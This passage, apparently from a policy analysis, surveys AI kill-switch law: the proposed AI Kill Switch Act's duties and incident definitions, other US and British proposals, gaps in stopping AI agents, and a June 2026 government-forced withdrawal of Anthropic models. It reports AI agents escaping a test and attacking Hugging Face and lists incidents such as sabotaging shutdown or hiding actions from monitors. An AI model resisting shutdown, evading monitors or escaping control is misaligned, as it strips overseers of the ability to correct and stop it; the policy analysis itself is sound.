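The act's main purpose is to protect private computing from government. The state may restrict it only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A state order to stop an AI system would probably have to pass the same test.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives that authority the power to stop the model. California legislators had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers, and in some circumstances operators of computing clusters, to be able to carry out a full shutdown. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

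For infrastructure, the federal Securing Energy Infrastructure Act paid for research into analog backups, but did not require any company to install them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the US Congress, would cover AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies offering a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

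Covered companies would have to be able to do four things: stop the model from producing output, end all users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The bill defines four kinds of incident:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
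- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last definition has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it could cover an AI agent that cheats on a customer's coding task. The bill limits this by requiring any order to be proportionate, but officials would decide what is proportionate.

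If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order any of the four actions. The company would have to comply and confirm that it had, and the department would have to verify this. The company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The department would have five days to respond to the petition, and a failure to respond would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the department answered, and longer if the company had to go to court.

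The penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day. For a company earning $500 million a year from its AI, each day of defiance would cost at most about two weeks' revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year would earn $20 million in three and a half hours. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, would be $1.5 billion for the larger company, equal to 75 days of the American fine at its maximum.

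The bill does not require a physical override. A company could perform all four actions by changing settings on its own servers. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the kill switch would not be a physical switch and would rely on the company's cooperation. The department could inspect the site to verify a stop, but the bill does not authorise the department's staff to open a breaker themselves. It makes sense to try software first when suspending one account, but software is a poor last resort against an AI that has gained control of it.

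The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that its sponsors cited. It covers only systems that a company offers to others and earns money from, and OpenAI had not released the model involved. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. A lawyer could argue that the attack was not part of red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

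The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends in early January. If that fails, someone will have to reintroduce it, though by then Democrats will control the House and Lieu will be in its leadership.

### Other proposals in Congress and California

Feldgoise and colleagues list Senate bill 5417 and a House bill by Representative Tom Kean among recent proposals to require AI kill switches. Neither had become law by late November.

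Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to build in a way for people to shut a system down in an emergency, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. In September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected, warning that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology. His objection does not show how a full vote would have gone.

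On September 18, 2026, California's governor signed an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". An executive order directs the state's own agencies, so requiring private companies to build a kill switch would normally take a statute or a rule based on one.

Congress may also limit what states can do. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The list does not mention shutdown duties, but a state would find it hard to use a shutdown power if it could not require companies to report incidents. One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed in November to keep more protective state laws, and Lieu wants the same.

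### Britain's objection

In Britain, a proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covered emergency shutdowns of data centres and exercises to prepare for them. It would have come closer to a physical override than any of the American bills.

In September 2026, the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The reason quoted was that Britain would still face superintelligent systems created in the United States.

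Britain cannot rely on a national kill switch for protection against AI worldwide, because British officials cannot open a breaker in Virginia, and a company that had to stop in Britain could serve British customers from abroad. But the power to shut down AI would still cover any system running in a British data centre, including one developed in America. Borders limit the value of exercises even less. If a foreign AI attacked British hospitals or power stations, practice in isolating equipment and working without it would help.

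### What a stop order leaves out

Perez finds that no law fully explains how companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may restart, even where officials can order the stop. He identifies six places to stop an AI agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. No legal instrument in force covers the server running the agent's program, the chips, or the power supply, which are the places where a physical override would work at a data centre.

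| After an order to stop | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Companies notify one another and the authorities | An order goes to one company |
| Evidence | No rule specific to a stop | The company preserves the model's weights and operating data |
| Proof that the system has stopped | None required | The company confirms, and the department checks |
| Conditions for restarting | None | None |

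Coordination matters because different companies often control these six places. Perez compares the problem to the Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but the group could not compel anyone, because members who disliked an instruction could leave. Volunteers may cooperate against a worm that threatens all of them, but they have less reason to cooperate when stopping an AI agent would mean one of them loses its main product.

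The EU's rules can also assign the duty to the wrong company. A firm that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system becomes the legal provider and takes over the provider's duties. The original developer may still run the model and be better able to stop it. The developer must help the new provider comply with the Act, but this requirement is aimed at certifying the system before use, not at stopping it later.

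Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping a system quickly. If an operator suspects that an agent has sent instructions to other companies' systems, cutting the power might destroy the logs that show where those instructions went. The operator could preserve more evidence by disconnecting the network first, copying the logs and then cutting the power, as long as the agent could do no further harm inside the building. No existing law sets an order for these steps, and neither does the AI Kill Switch Act.

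The person who has to decide may also lack independent information. In the EU, the company using a system monitors it for danger by following the supplier's instructions. Most of the other laws also rely on the regulated company's reports, and give bystanders no way to trigger a stop. Perez's proposed duty to fit a manual control would change that for physical machines.

### The June 2026 directive as a test

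The US government has already forced a leading AI company to withdraw its models, without a law written for that purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Fable was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with filters that diverted requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. This led the company to withdraw them for everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

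The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the filters, but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process "grounded in technical facts". The company then trained a new filter against the bypass, the government validated it, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days.

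Supporters of a government power can point to the speed, since officials do not share a company's financial reasons to wait. The episode also weakens one argument for the AI Kill Switch Act, since Anthropic evidently had the technical ability to withdraw its models. Giella reports a related objection from Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, who argues that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and that legislators should require monitoring instead. The Hugging Face attack supports him on monitoring, because for four days nobody knew that the agents were OpenAI's, so officials would not have known which company to order to stop. But monitoring would only have identified the company, and stopping the agents would still have required a reliable way to shut them down.

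Accountability is the other main argument for a statute. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) quotes Lieu arguing that the government should have "clear authority and process". The public could see little of either in the June directive. An official could have issued a similar order to punish a company for its politics, and outsiders would have struggled to tell the difference. Lieu's bill would require the department to report each order to Congress and would allow a court to review it.

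But the bill would probably not have applied in June. A user finding a way around a filter is not one of the four incidents it covers. The bill also does not limit the export-control powers that the government used, so officials could keep using that older, less transparent route whenever it was more convenient. A new statute would improve accountability only if it also restricted that route, or at least required the same reasons and review for using it.

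The directive was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans, including security teams that used Mythos 5 to defend their systems. Fable had been public for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for a year could do far more damage. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about business continuity under Lieu's bill. The bill would make Homeland Security consider requiring a switch to a backup or an earlier version of the model, but it would not require users to have a fallback of their own.

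Users abroad are in a weaker position because they depend on a government they cannot vote out. Politico reports that other governments have grown wary of Washington's control over American models, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. This gives Britain another reason to practise working without a foreign model, even if it never adopts a kill switch.

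Perez proposes emergency orders that would avoid some of these problems. Each order would name the activity to stop, give reasons, limit the disruption to other users, and specify who could approve a restart and on what conditions. It would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary. Officials could also send these orders to the companies that run the servers. They would still need some power to act on incomplete evidence, because waiting for proof could let an AI copy itself. An expiry date makes that power safer, since the government would have to justify a mistaken order again or let it lapse.
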